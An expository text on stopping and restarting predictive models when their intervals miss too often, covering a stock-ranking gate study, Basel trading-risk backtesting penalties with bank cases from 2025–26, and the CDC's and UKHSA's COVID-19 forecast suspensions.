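The effect on profit, which Sanderink measured with the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility), was disappointing. The portfolios in the first two rows of the next table use equal weights within each side. The portfolio in the third row gives volatile shares less weight and cuts the positions with the most uncertain predictions by 30%.

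| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, whole period | Sharpe ratio, 2024 test | Largest loss, March–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 2.73 | 1.65 | 7.4% |
| Gate | 1.93 | −0.32 | 7.4% |
| Gate with adjusted positions | 1.88 | 0.93 | 6.7% |

The gate reduced returns and by itself did not reduce the largest loss. The portfolio holds only the top and bottom ten shares, so it can make money even when the ranking as a whole is poor. In that case, a gate that tracks the whole ranking will stop a profitable strategy. The 2024 Sharpe ratios are very uncertain because they rest on only five monthly returns. A version that scaled the portfolio in proportion to the gate score did even worse in 2024, with a Sharpe ratio of −0.34, because it kept positions small during the recovery.

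Sanderink also compared the gate with a rule based on the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, in eight market periods. The gate was right in seven periods and the VIX rule in five. In its three errors, the VIX rule stopped trading because expected volatility was high, although the ranking still worked. The gate's one error was in the meme-stock boom of 2021, when its average score was 0.210, just above the threshold. However, these results are based on averages for each period. The gate was counted as right in 2018, for example, although it was closed on 62% of days and the ranking worked on average. Only five of the eight periods were crises, and the difference between the rules was not statistically significant.

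Because results arrive late, the gate's underlying health score was still normal in March 2024, when the rank correlation fell to −0.112, and the gate did not close until April. To shorten the delay, Sanderink also tested a monitor that scores each ranking after five trading days instead of 20. Of 21 breakdowns without warning from the inputs, it detected ten, while the slower monitor detected five at the same false-alarm rate. When both detected a breakdown, the faster one typically did so 25 trading days earlier.

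### Why uncertain predictions don't reveal a failing market

The model also estimates how wrong each share's rank is likely to be. These estimates were useful for comparing shares on the same day, so it seems reasonable to average them and stop trading when the average is high. Sanderink proves a limit on this approach. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that a normal and a failing market assign to any pattern of inputs. A detector that uses only the uncertainty estimates can be right at most

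½ × (1 + δ)

of the time, averaged over the two kinds of market. With δ = 0.1 it can reach 55%. With δ = 0 it can only guess, like an input alarm when house prices fall but the homes stay the same.

In an experiment with images, Sanderink corrupted batches of 10,000, and the average uncertainty almost always identified the batches on which a classifier did badly. When Sanderink instead changed the correct labels and left the images alone, the average uncertainty did no better than chance. Across the daily share rankings, it was higher on a bad day than on a good one only 55% of the time.

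A live episode in April 2026 also showed the value of a second trigger. On 2 April the US government announced broad tariffs, and in the week of 6 April the rank correlation was −0.604. The gate score was 0.330 that week and 0.247 a week later, staying above 0.2. A separate rule combining poor recent results with large changes in the inputs cut the portfolio to about 15% of its normal size by 13 April. This single episode, with four weekly rankings, shows only that the alarms worked as designed.

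Both studies cover one trading system and a narrow group of shares that Sanderink chose partly with hindsight. Sanderink also already knew what kind of failure had occurred in 2024 when designing the gate. The proof doesn't depend on any of this, but the threshold of 0.2 does, and another firm has no reason to adopt that threshold.

### Restarting

After a stop, the firm should keep valuing homes and recording intervals without acting on them. This takes little extra work, and when the homes sell to other buyers, the firm can check whether the prices fell inside its intervals. A lender that stops lending sees no repayments on new loans, so it may have to approve a small random sample of applications by hand to find out whether its model works again.

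If the firm repairs its model today, it has to wait nine weeks for the first sales of newly valued homes. It can get some evidence sooner by having the repaired model issue intervals for the 900 homes whose outcomes are still pending, some of which will sell next week. The test is fair in that nobody knows the prices yet, but it is easier than the real task because the model predicts those prices only a week ahead instead of nine. Good results could justify a small trial but not a full return to automation.

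The firm should require a better record to restart automatic offers than to continue them. Before the stop, it put the chance of a failure at one in 20 and tolerated six misses in 28 sales. After a failure, it might think there is only a 50% chance that the repair worked. It would then need four or fewer misses in 28 sales to bring the probability of failure below 15%, the level at which automatic offers become worthwhile. A sound model would pass this test 86% of the time. A model with a 34% miss rate would pass only 2% of the time, but one with a 20% miss rate would pass 31%.

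To exclude smaller faults, the firm needs more outcomes and must tolerate some miss rates above its 10% target. Li and Zhu prove that if a rule has at most a 5% chance of wrongly approving any model with a miss rate above 10%, it also has at most a 5% chance of ever approving one with a rate of exactly 10%. The firm could therefore wait forever to approve a model that exactly meets its target. If it accepts any miss rate up to 15%, it needs about 282 outcomes, or seven weeks of sales, for an 80% chance of approving a model with a rate of 10%, based on the sample-size formula for a single test. With a limit of 12.5%, it needs about 1,000 outcomes.

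The firm should start a new test when it recalibrates, because the old misses belong to intervals it no longer issues. It should still keep the pooled count across model versions. Each new test adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance below 5%, the firm can raise the betting score's alarm threshold from 20 to 40 for the first version, 80 for the second, 160 for the third and so on, although a faulty later version will take longer to fail its test.

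It can then restore automatic offers in steps, perhaps five purchases a week, then 10, then 20. Silent predictions can't show which offers owners will accept, so it needs to count separately how many of the first purchases have prices below the interval.

### When many firms stop at once

A breaker that protects one firm can do damage if its competitors use similar models and thresholds. Suppose five firms each account for 6% of home purchases in a town, and each percentage point of lost demand lowers prices by 0.2%. If one firm stops, a $400,000 home loses $4,800 in value and the firm's miss rate rises from 10% to about 11%. If all five stop, the home loses $24,000 and the miss rate rises to 26%. A false alarm could therefore cause the misses that make it look correct, and the low prices would then keep the breakers from resetting.

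The firms could reduce this risk by using different models and cutting their purchases gradually. But when firms stop together, most of the damage falls on homeowners and other buyers, so no firm's cost rule fully counts it. Each firm should at least test its plan against a market in which the others have stopped too, because it may then have to sell nine weeks of purchases to far fewer buyers.

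## How bank regulators penalise and disable trading-risk models

Bank regulation has the most developed legal rules for stopping a model when its coverage falls. The rules set in advance how many misses a bank's trading-risk model may have in a year. If the model exceeds the limit for the bank as a whole, the bank needs extra capital, by an amount the rules also set. If it has too many misses for a single trading desk, the bank has to stop using it for that desk. The desk can keep trading in both cases, but the bank has to fund more of its positions with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses, and less with borrowed money.

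### The bank-wide multiplier

A bank with permission to use its own model multiplies the model's risk estimate by a factor to get its capital requirement. The factor depends on how many losses exceeded the 99% VaR in the last 250 trading days. Under the revised rules, the risk estimate is an expected shortfall, but supervisors still count losses that exceed the VaR. A bank with an estimate of $100 million needs $150 million of capital if it has had up to four such losses, $170 million after five and $200 million after ten.

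The next table shows the Basel Committee's revised scale and the older one from 1996, which US banks still use. The last column gives the increase in VaR that would restore 99% coverage if trading results followed a bell curve and the bank's true miss rate equalled the observed one.

| Misses in 250 days | Revised multiplier | Older multiplier | Increase over the minimum (revised) | Increase needed for 99% coverage |
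|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1.50 | 3.00 | None | – |
| 5 | 1.70 | 3.40 | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 1.76 | 3.50 | 17% | 18% |
| 7 | 1.83 | 3.65 | 22% | 22% |
| 8 | 1.88 | 3.75 | 25% | 26% |
| 9 | 1.92 | 3.85 | 28% | 29% |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | 4.00 | 33% | 33% (at ten) |

The last two columns are close because the Basel Committee wants the increase to return the model to 99% coverage. Five misses in 250 days imply 98% coverage. On a bell curve, 98% coverage puts VaR 2.05 standard deviations from the average, and 99% coverage puts it at 2.33, which is 13% further. The older scale is about twice the revised one at every step, so the percentage penalties are nearly the same.

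The Committee adds that "fat tails", meaning more extreme losses than a bell curve predicts, also influenced its choice of increments, but the increments make little allowance for them. If losses followed a common fat-tailed alternative, Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the bank would need a 25% increase after five misses and 61% after ten. The minimum multiplier of 1.50 includes a cushion, but a bank with no misses has the same one.

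Supervisors generally follow the scale in the amber zone, from five to nine misses. At ten, they must either raise the multiplier to 2.00 or withdraw permission to use the model. They can withdraw it earlier if they find severe problems with the model. The bank must document and explain every miss.

The bank may leave out a miss if it came from a risk that is traded too rarely to model, and if the separate capital the bank already holds for that risk exceeds the whole loss. If a desk loses €1.5 million against a VaR of €1 million, separate capital of €0.8 million is not enough, even though it covers the €0.5 million of the loss above the VaR.

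### Disabling one desk's model

The revised rules add a limit on misses for each desk. If a desk has more than 12 misses at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5% within 12 months, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the standardised approach, a formula with risk weights chosen by regulators. The bank can still use the disabled model to manage its own risk.

Switching to the new standardised approach can raise a bank's capital requirement by much more than the multiplier, which adds at most a third. According to a Risk.net headline on Lightnews (2025), the increase in trading-book capital would be 2.5 to 2.8 times for BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and Société Générale if they switched.

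Perhaps for that reason, the limits are very lenient. A desk with an accurate model should average 2.5 misses a year at 99% and 6.25 at 97.5%, and each limit is nearly five times that. The Basel Committee's error table gives the chance that a faulty model stays within the 99% limit. The second column below adds how far too low the VaR would be if the desk's results followed a bell curve.

| True coverage of the 99% VaR | VaR too low by | Average misses a year | Chance of 12 or fewer |
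|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 12% | 5 | 99.8% |
| 97% | 19% | 7.5 | 96.0% |
| 96% | 25% | 10 | 79.5% |
| 95% | 29% | 12.5 | 51.8% |

A desk whose losses exceed its VaR five times as often as they should therefore has a better than even chance of keeping its model for the year. The second count hardly helps. If the desk's 97.5% VaR is also 29% too low, it should have about 21 misses at that level, and it would have more than 30 only about 2% of the time. (Using the larger of the actual and hypothetical counts makes detection somewhat more likely.)

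A lenient limit does prevent false alarms. If misses are independent, a sound desk would have more than 12 in a year about once in 500,000 years. With a cut-off of ten misses, a bank with 50 sound desks would still have only a 1% to 2% chance of wrongly losing at least one model in a given year, and the chance of failing to catch a desk with 95% coverage would fall from 51.8% to 19.5%. Real misses cluster, so false alarms would be more common than this, but one in 500,000 is far below a rate that would trouble a bank.

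Each desk must also pass a test of how well its model explains its daily results. The bank compares the hypothetical profit or loss with the figure the risk model produces from the same day's price changes. Over 250 days, it calculates the rank correlation between the two series and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the shares of days on which each series falls below the same value. A desk is green if the correlation is above 0.80 and the distance is below 0.09. It is red, and can no longer use its model, if the correlation is below 0.70 or the distance is above 0.12. Any other desk is amber, and the bank must hold extra capital for it.

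The two measures detect different faults. If a model registers half of every gain and loss, the correlation is still 1, but the distance is about 0.16 when gains and losses follow a bell curve, which puts the model in the red zone. The test uses every trading day, not just those with rare large losses, so it can find an omitted risk much sooner than a count of misses. It can't detect that a VaR is too low when the bank has estimated it from a calm year, because both series use the current day's price changes.

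### Returning to the model

A disabled desk can use its model again once it is green on the explanation test and has stayed within both limits on misses for the past 12 months. A desk that is already using its model can keep it with an amber result, so the explanation test is stricter for restarting than for continuing. The home-buying firm's rule should also be stricter for restarting.

A desk returning to its model faces no stricter limit on misses, and the count still includes misses from before a repair. A desk with true coverage of 95% that never repaired its model would average 12.5 misses a year, so it could fall back below the limit by luck alone.

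A bank's qualifying desks must also together account for at least 10% of its market-risk capital for the bank to use internal models, and the bank checks this every quarter. Suppose qualifying desks account for $120 million of a $1 billion requirement, and desks accounting for $30 million of that lose their models. The remaining $90 million is only 9% of the requirement, so the bank loses permission to use internal models for those desks too, even though nothing is wrong with their models.

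### Where the revised rules apply

As of early December 2026, the desk limit did not yet determine bank capital in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. Canada, Japan and Switzerland had adopted the revised trading-book rules.

In March 2026, US regulators proposed a framework for the largest banks that would implement the remaining parts of Basel III, the international package that includes these rules. It would replace the current "advanced approaches", under which banks use their own models for several kinds of risk, according to *Capital Recalibration*, a summary by the law firm Moore & Van Allen. The regulators also made other proposals, including a change to the capital surcharge for the largest banks. Those banks were still arguing with one another over the surcharge in late August, according to Kitco's *Wall St banks turn on each other as capital fight nears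 endgame* (2026).

The EU has enacted the revised rules but has twice postponed applying them to trading-book capital, most recently to 1 January 2027. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, plans to start most of its version on the same day. It has delayed the internal-models part, which contains the desk limit, until 1 January 2028.

The penalties of 2025 and 2026 at US and British banks therefore came from the older bank-wide scale, with multipliers from 3 to 4.

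### JPMorganChase's extra half-point

In April 2025, President Trump announced broad tariffs, and markets were extremely volatile for about six weeks. JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, had two misses between April and June, bringing its total to six in nine months, as the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs*. The bank's multiplier rose to 3.5, above the minimum for the first time since 2022.

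The size of the penalty follows from JPMorganChase's own filing. The multiplier applies to two averages, a ten-day VaR of $211 million and a "stressed" VaR of $441 million, which the bank calculates from a past period of financial stress. The extra capital was therefore

0.5 × ($211 million + $441 million) = $326 million

Regulators multiply the extra capital requirement by 12.5 to express it as risk-weighted assets, which gives the $4.1 billion in Risk.net's headline. This increased the bank's risk-weighted assets for market risk by only about 4%, because most of the total comes from charges that the backtesting multiplier doesn't affect. The bank's Tier 1 (core) capital was $303 billion, roughly 930 times the extra requirement.

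The bank keeps the $326 million but has to fund that much with shareholders' money. If shareholders expect a return of 10%, this costs about $33 million a year. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that the bank's trading revenue averaged $139 million a day in that quarter, so about two hours of trading would cover a year's cost. The penalty is too small to make such a bank trade much less, and JPMorganChase's trading assets reached a record $888 billion that June.

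The rules seem to have set the increase automatically, since six misses correspond to exactly 3.5 on the scale. Global Trading presents it as a crackdown by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but also quotes sources who say it was automatic. An advantage of an automatic penalty is that nobody at the Federal Reserve had to decide whether the tariffs excused the misses.

JPMorganChase reported that its multiplier was back at the minimum of 3.0 by 31 December 2025. The misses from late 2024 were by then too old to count, so the bank could have returned to the minimum without improving its model. The penalty also came late, mostly in the second half of 2025, after the volatile weeks had passed.

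JPMorganChase had two more misses in the first quarter of 2026 and kept its multiplier of 3.0. If both misses from the previous spring still counted, it had four, the most a bank can have without its multiplier rising. In its next filing, the bank reported no misses for the second quarter and explained that the number can differ from one per 100 days when markets are much more or less volatile than in the 12 months of data behind its VaR. That is a fair explanation, but it also implies that the model adjusts slowly when volatility changes.

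### Barclays, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America

Barclays had four hypothetical misses and one actual miss in the second quarter of 2025, and its model left the green zone for the first time since 2018, as Risk.net reported in *Barclays logs five VAR breaches amid tariff turmoil*. The official total uses only the larger of the two counts, so that quarter added four misses. The 12-month total was five in June, presumably because it still included an older miss. According to *November VAR breach keeps Barclays in amber zone*, a further miss in November kept the total at five at the end of the year, and Barclays would have returned to the green zone without it.

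Goldman Sachs had two misses in the second quarter of 2025, on days when it lost $153 million and $142 million. It had one in the fourth quarter, according to *Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4*, and three in the first quarter of 2026. Risk.net's *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* reported that these misses pushed the bank's multiplier above three for the first time in more than a decade. Five or six of them must have counted towards the multiplier, which corresponds to a value of 3.4 or 3.5.

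The article's Japanese edition, *ウォール街の大手金融機関でVAR違反が相次いでいる*, also gives the size of the three misses in early 2026. The largest loss was more than double the VaR and the other two were 141% and 131.6% of it, but all three count equally on the scale.

Buttle (2026), in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*, reported on 25 November that misses at US banks more than doubled in a volatile third quarter of 2026, and that both Bank of America and Goldman Sachs received higher multipliers. Bank of America had no misses in the last quarter of 2025 and two in the first quarter of 2026, so it must have had at least three more between April and September.

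In these cases the breaker worked mechanically, in that the multipliers rose after the misses and the banks published the higher multipliers. This isn't evidence that the penalties led any bank to improve its model or reduce its risk.

### Whether it pays to overstate VaR

The multiplier alone gives a bank no reason to avoid misses by reporting a VaR that is too high. The next table shows the average capital requirement of a bank whose correct risk estimate is $100 million, calculated from the probabilities in the Basel Committee's error table and the revised scale. The first row is a separate calculation for a VaR that is 10% too high. All rows assume a bell curve and independent misses.

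| Reported estimate | True coverage | Average multiplier | Average capital requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 million | 99.5% | 1.50 | $165 million |
| $100 million | 99% | 1.53 | $153 million |
| $88 million | 98% | 1.66 | $147 million |
| $81 million | 97% | 1.82 | $147 million |
| $71 million | 95% | 1.97 | $140 million |

Overstating the risk by 10% almost eliminates the penalties but raises the total capital requirement by about 8%. Understating the risk by 29% lowers the requirement by about 8%, even after the penalties. On average, the penalty scale corrects for most, but not all, of the effect of a low VaR and adds no further charge.

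The main deterrent is the possibility of losing permission to use the model. A bank whose model had 95% coverage would be in the red zone, with ten or more misses, in about 80% of years, and its supervisor could then move it to the standardised approach. This gives a bank that doubts its model a reason to add a margin. If its true coverage were 97%, it would reach ten misses in 22% of years, and raising its VaR by 10% would reduce that to under 3%. If the model were sound, however, the margin would make the bank overstate its risk. Banks also have a reason to avoid misses because they must explain each one to their supervisor and the trade press reports them.

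There is a little evidence that banks respond this way. *US banks' loss-to-VAR ratios fell in Q3* reports that the largest daily losses at top US banks fell from 105% of VaR in one quarter to 84% in the next, and suggests that banks may have made their models more cautious. If a 99% VaR is accurate and daily profits and losses follow a bell curve, the largest loss in a quarter should average about 100% of VaR. The 84% could mean that VaR was too high, but a quiet quarter would produce the same figure. The frequent misses at JPMorganChase and Goldman Sachs in 2025 and 2026 don't suggest that their VaRs were too high.

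Overstating VaR would also weaken the breaker. If a bank's VaR is 40% too high, volatility can rise by 40% before coverage falls to the promised 99%, and the supervisor sees almost no misses in the meantime. The supervisor can't detect the overstatement from a year's count of misses, because a bank with an accurate VaR can also go a year without one.

### The relief of 2020

In the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic hit financial markets, Bank of America had seven misses, according to *Bank of America, BNY Mellon incur VAR breaches*. If a bank's model were sound and its misses independent, it would have that many in about one quarter out of 300,000. Seven misses correspond to a multiplier of 3.65.

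European supervisors softened the penalties in 2020. On 30 March, the PRA let banks offset a higher multiplier by reducing another part of their market-risk requirement. In April, the ECB lowered the part of the multiplier that it sets by judgement, to compensate for the part that rises with misses. In June, an EU law went further and allowed supervisors to exclude misses from 2020 and 2021, provided that flaws in the model had not caused them.

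The case for relief is that the penalty rises during a crisis, when it can do the most harm. Suppose a bank's risk estimate doubles in a crisis from $100 million to $200 million, and ten misses raise its multiplier from 3 to 4. Its capital requirement rises from $300 million to $800 million, and $200 million of the increase comes from the multiplier. If many banks then sell assets to reduce their requirements, prices fall further and cause more misses. Global Trading similarly warned in 2025 that unwinding the banks' huge positions could itself create volatility. The multiplier may also correct an error that the VaR has already corrected. Once the losses of March 2020 enter its data, the VaR rises by itself, but the misses keep the multiplier high for a year.

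However, a safeguard gives little protection if supervisors suspend it when it is triggered, and banks that expect relief have less reason to build models that adjust quickly. A model that adjusts slowly also produces a cluster of misses in a crisis, so it's hard to tell bad luck from a flawed model. The EU law required supervisors to make this distinction for each bank, at a time when every bank could blame the pandemic.

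The Basel Committee's revised rules apply a version of its 1996 exception to trading desks. Supervisors may let desks keep their models despite too many misses, but should require them to update the models quickly. That condition is important because it requires the bank to act in return for the relief.

The ECB's method seems better than excluding misses, because it reduced the extra capital but kept the misses on record. Supervisors could also write the relief into the rule in advance. They might phase in the extra capital over a year if most banks had misses on the same days, but require a bank with far more misses than the others to hold the full amount immediately. This would reduce forced selling in a crisis, and supervisors wouldn't have to decide during one whether the breaker still applied.

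## Epidemic forecasts, clearing-house margin, power reserves and home buying

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) posted weekly forecasts of reported cases with 95% prediction intervals. The intervals missed far too often whenever a large wave was growing, and the CDC eventually stopped posting them. Bank supervisors have a table that sets the consequence of each miss in advance, whereas the people who ran the epidemic forecasts mostly had to decide during the pandemic how many misses were too many.

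### The forecasts and the evidence on them

The forecasts came from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts ran in partnership with the CDC. Dozens of teams from universities, companies and government sent it predictions every week. Case forecasts gave seven quantiles for the number of cases that a county, a state or the whole country would report in each of the next four weeks. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles were the ends of a 95% interval. The Hub combined the teams' forecasts into an "ensemble" by taking the median of the teams' values for each quantile. According to the Hub, CDC staff reviewed the ensemble and posted it later in the week.

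Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts that 24 teams submitted between the summer of 2020 and December 2021. This is much less evidence than it sounds. About 97% of the forecasts were for single counties, and all of them came from the same 73 weeks. When a new variant spreads, forecasts for many places fail together. If the misses of any two states in the same week had a correlation of 0.5, then 50 states would provide about as much evidence as two independent outcomes:

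50 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 2

The record is best read as a test on three large waves: the winter of 2020–21, the Delta variant in summer and autumn 2021, and the start of Omicron that December.

Forecasts could be checked against reported cases quickly, after about one week for a one-week-ahead forecast and about four weeks for a four-week-ahead forecast. States later revised some of their counts, but Lopez and colleagues' main results hardly changed when they left out the revised weeks.

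### Coverage fell as cases rose

Most teams' intervals were far too narrow. The worst 95% intervals contained the reported number only 23% of the time, and no team's 50% intervals contained it more than 36% of the time at any geographic scale. The LNQ-ens1 model had at least 90% coverage for counties, states and the nation, but its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so its record excludes the Delta and Omicron waves.

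In all three waves, coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% while cases were growing, which was when people most needed a forecast. In November 2020, coverage was below 50% even for the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts for states and territories. In the last forecasts the CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

The teams generally predicted too few cases when an epidemic was growing and too many when it was shrinking. These errors partly cancel when averaged over a whole wave, but a health department that runs short of tests in July isn't helped by an overestimate in August. Anyone who planned for the upper end of the interval as a precaution would still have prepared for too few cases while the epidemic was growing.

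Low coverage in growing waves does not by itself prove that the intervals were wrong. Nobody knows for certain that a week belongs to a surge until later, so judging surge forecasts separately is like grouping homes by whether they went on to start a bidding war. Suppose a sound forecast misses 5% of the time, and all its misses come in surges that make up a tenth of all weeks. Its coverage during surges would be 50%. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, who included the Hub's leaders, raised this problem themselves. They found two better reasons to distrust the case forecasts. Coverage over the whole record was below 80% at three and four weeks ahead, and the misses continued for several weeks in a row in more than one wave.

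### Losing to a flat line

The Hub also compared every team with a simple baseline, which predicted that next week's cases would equal last week's and added a wide interval based on past changes. Lopez and colleagues report that only seven of 22 models, including the ensemble, beat the baseline for states.

The score they used, the weighted interval score, charges a forecaster for width as well as for misses. For a 95% interval, the charge is

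0.025 × width + distance by which the outcome falls outside

and the full score averages such charges over several intervals, together with the error of the median. Suppose one team forecasts 900 to 1,100 cases and another 600 to 1,400. If 1,000 people test positive, the first team's charge is 5 and the second team's is 20. If 1,200 do, the first team's charge rises to 105, while the second team's stays at 20. The narrow interval is better on average only if misses of that size happen less than 15% of the time.

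The baseline's flat line was a poor prediction while cases were rising or falling, but it still outscored most teams in those periods because its prediction intervals were wider. A monitor that includes such a simple baseline can detect a forecast that performs worse than it, even if the monitor's operators disagree about how much coverage to require.

### A threshold chosen after the fact

On 6 September 2021 the Hub shortened the official ensemble's case forecasts from four weeks to two, and on 27 September to one. It also cut forecasts of hospital admissions from 28 days to 14. Reich and colleagues acknowledge that they had no criteria in place before making these cuts. After looking at the plots, they settled on an informal rule that a forecast reliable enough to publish should never have more than three consecutive weeks in which its 95% intervals covered fewer than half of the outcomes.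 Nearly all the forecasts they suspended had broken this rule.

For one-week-ahead forecasts, this rule is very lenient. In the extreme case where all states hit or miss together, and if weeks are independent, a sound forecast has a 0.05⁴ chance, or one in 160,000, of missing every week in a given four-week run.

The same rule is much stricter at four weeks ahead, because one surprise, such as a new variant, can make four forecasts in a row fail if the team issued them all before it happened. A sound forecast whose misses always came in runs of four would break the rule about once every 80 weeks, since four misses in 80 weeks is 5%. The Hub had collected case forecasts for a little over a year, so one violation at this horizon would have been weak evidence. Repeated failures in separate waves, with overall coverage below 80%, were much stronger evidence.

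A rule of this form also takes at least four weeks to respond, and cases growing by 50% a week would be about five times as high by then. A shorter run, or a limit on how far coverage may fall below 50% in a single week, would have given an earlier warning but also more false alarms.

The Hub chose its rule only after seeing the failures, so the rule could not protect anyone from them. If the Hub had adopted the rule in the summer of 2020 and checked it every week, it would probably have withdrawn some of the longer-range forecasts during the first winter wave, months before it did. This is a guess, because a rule written in a quiet summer might well have been more lenient.

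Shortening the horizon was a sensible fallback because the one-week-ahead intervals had mostly worked, with coverage over the whole record between 89% and 92% for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The Hub had only begun to study the milder option of widening the intervals according to past errors. Reich and colleagues hoped this would improve coverage but feared the intervals might become too wide to guide decisions.

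The Hub also kept producing the four-week forecasts as a separate research product, so it could still measure their coverage. Reich and colleagues were cautious about restoring them because forecasts three or four weeks ahead can look accurate for months and then fail for a long stretch. They wanted to see good results during both the rise and the fall of another wave. This is a better test than a fixed number of weeks, because the intervals would often contain the outcome during a quiet spring, and that would give almost no information about how they would perform in the next surge.

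### The CDC's decision and its two dates

The CDC had its own criteria for which forecasts to post each week. Reich and colleagues mention them in a footnote, without giving figures, and add that they changed over time. The agency might post only one-week-ahead case forecasts in one week and all four horizons in another. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub similarly describes CDC rules, based on recent performance, for choosing how many days ahead to forecast hospital admissions. Unlike the Hub, the CDC therefore had a procedure that could restrict forecasts. But this does not establish that a coverage threshold fixed in advance triggered the decision to stop posting case forecasts altogether.

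The sources disagree about when that happened. Lopez and colleagues, several of whom worked at the CDC, date it to December 2021. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* gives the exact date as 22 December and the reason as low reliability. However, CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* (2023) dates the end of case forecasts to February 2022.

HHS, the CDC's parent department, released *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022) on 26 January. The notice announced that the CDC would keep collecting and analysing case forecasts but would not summarise them "until sustained improvements in performance are observed". The CDC therefore probably suspended the forecasts in December, hoping to bring them back, and gave up in February. The notice did not define a sustained improvement, so forecasters had no target to meet.

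By 2023 the CDC was also attributing the stop to changes in testing practices, which meant it no longer knew what fraction of cases the official counts captured. This problem is different from intervals being too narrow, and better intervals would not have solved it. If people test themselves at home and never report the result, an interval can contain the reported count while the epidemic grows undetected. An interval can also miss the reported count because a state has closed its testing sites.

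The case forecasts remained public after the CDC stopped publishing them. On 28 December, six days after the CDC's decision, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2021) published a one-week-ahead case forecast on its own website, with a 95% interval from 1,064,300 to 2,026,100. The Hub continued to combine case forecasts until February 2023. Each organisation controlled only its own publication, so a reader who followed both saw the CDC withdraw the forecasts as unreliable while the Hub continued to issue them.

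When the CDC stopped posting the forecast at the start of the largest wave so far, officials who had other indicators were probably better off without it, even though that was when they had most use for a forecast. Its 95% interval had held less than half the time, and the forecast had missed in most places, generally on the low side. Lopez and colleagues recommend looking at several indicators together, such as reported cases, hospital admissions and estimates of how fast the virus is spreading. The CDC could also have posted a much wider interval, which would at least have shown that it didn't know how high cases would go.

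### Why death forecasts continued

The CDC kept publishing death forecasts until March 2023, more than a year after it stopped posting case forecasts. The death forecasts had had much better coverage. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, which covers 79 weeks up to October 2021, the ensemble's 95% intervals for states contained the observed deaths 90% of the time, averaged across forecasts one to four weeks ahead. Reich and colleagues found 88% coverage even at four weeks, and no sustained period below 50%.

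Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because the people who will die in the next few weeks have often already tested positive. Of the 28 models in the mortality study, 24 used reported cases as an input. There is no equally good early signal for cases. Infections come first, but nobody counts them directly, and internet searches and wastewater samples have helped only modestly or inconsistently. In Reich and colleagues' comparison, the ensemble's advantage over the baseline grew from 33% at one week to 47% at four weeks for deaths, but shrank at longer horizons for cases.

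Forecasts of deaths are reliable partly because the infections behind them have already happened, so they come too late to prevent many of those deaths. Biggerstaff, in *Connecting Forecasting Research to Decision-making Needs*, a presentation on the CDC's experience, notes that forecasts missed changes in trend, especially for early outcomes such as case reports. An agency that keeps only the forecasts with good coverage may therefore keep the ones that give the least warning.

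Three of the 28 models also did not match the ensemble's good average coverage, with 95% intervals that contained the outcome only 31% to 34% of the time. The study ended before Omicron, which disrupted the death forecasts too. The Christian Post's *Up to 88K COVID-19 deaths, 1 million hospitalizations possible* reported that in January 2022 the CDC withheld its forecast of total national deaths because more outcomes than expected had fallen outside the intervals. The CDC continued to forecast new deaths, with a range of 10,400 to 31,000 for the week ending 5 February. By 26 January HHS listed forecasts of both new and total deaths as available, so this stop may have lasted only a couple of weeks.

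The CDC ended its weekly COVID-19 death forecasts on 13 March 2023 without citing poor coverage. In its notice, *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2023), the agency called them among the most reliable forecasts over time but repeated a warning against using them to decide whether or when a trend would change rapidly. Such a warning is the easiest fallback to put in place, but it works only if people read it.

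The CDC still forecasts hospital admissions. Its *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) predicted about 1,600 for the week ending 18 April 2026, with a 95% interval from 910 to 3,000. The upper end is more than three times the lower, even though the epidemic was small and slowly declining.

### England's winter of 2024–25

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) had better results with a less ambitious forecast. Each week it predicted daily hospital admissions for COVID-19 and influenza in England over the next 14 days. Ministers, public-health officials and hospital managers used the forecasts to plan beds, staff and supplies. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* that the 90% intervals usually had close to 90% coverage, both nationally and for smaller areas.

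The main exception came in mid-November, when influenza admissions began to rise earlier than expected and coverage dropped, much as in the American failures. Otherwise the influenza intervals tended to be slightly too wide and contained more than 90% of outcomes.

UKHSA received outcome data quickly, and later revisions were small. Hospitals could revise their figures for up to 14 days, but the average revision was only 1.3% for COVID-19 and 4% for influenza. Each week, UKHSA's modellers could leave a model out of the ensemble if its predictions looked implausible. They relied on judgement rather than a fixed coverage threshold, so the process resembles a weekly correction more than an automatic stop.

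UKHSA stopped its forecasts once, over Christmas and New Year, because staff were away and hospitals reported on a different schedule. It had agreed the pause with users, and coverage played no part in the decision. Influenza admissions peaked during the pause, and users had to rely on old forecasts. When Kennedy and colleagues later ran the models for those weeks, the results were poor. UKHSA issued no intervals during the pause, so the season's coverage figures leave out some of the hardest weeks to forecast.

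Some users mainly wanted to know whether admissions would go up or down, and intervals with good coverage did not always tell them. UKHSA classed a change of at least 20% over two weeks as an increase or a decrease, and anything smaller as stable. Nationally, the category it rated most likely was correct 63% of the time for influenza and 56% for COVID-19. For COVID-19 in local areas the figure was 35%, barely better than picking one of the three categories at random. An interval that includes both a rise and a fall can contain the outcome without helping a manager decide whether to open another ward.

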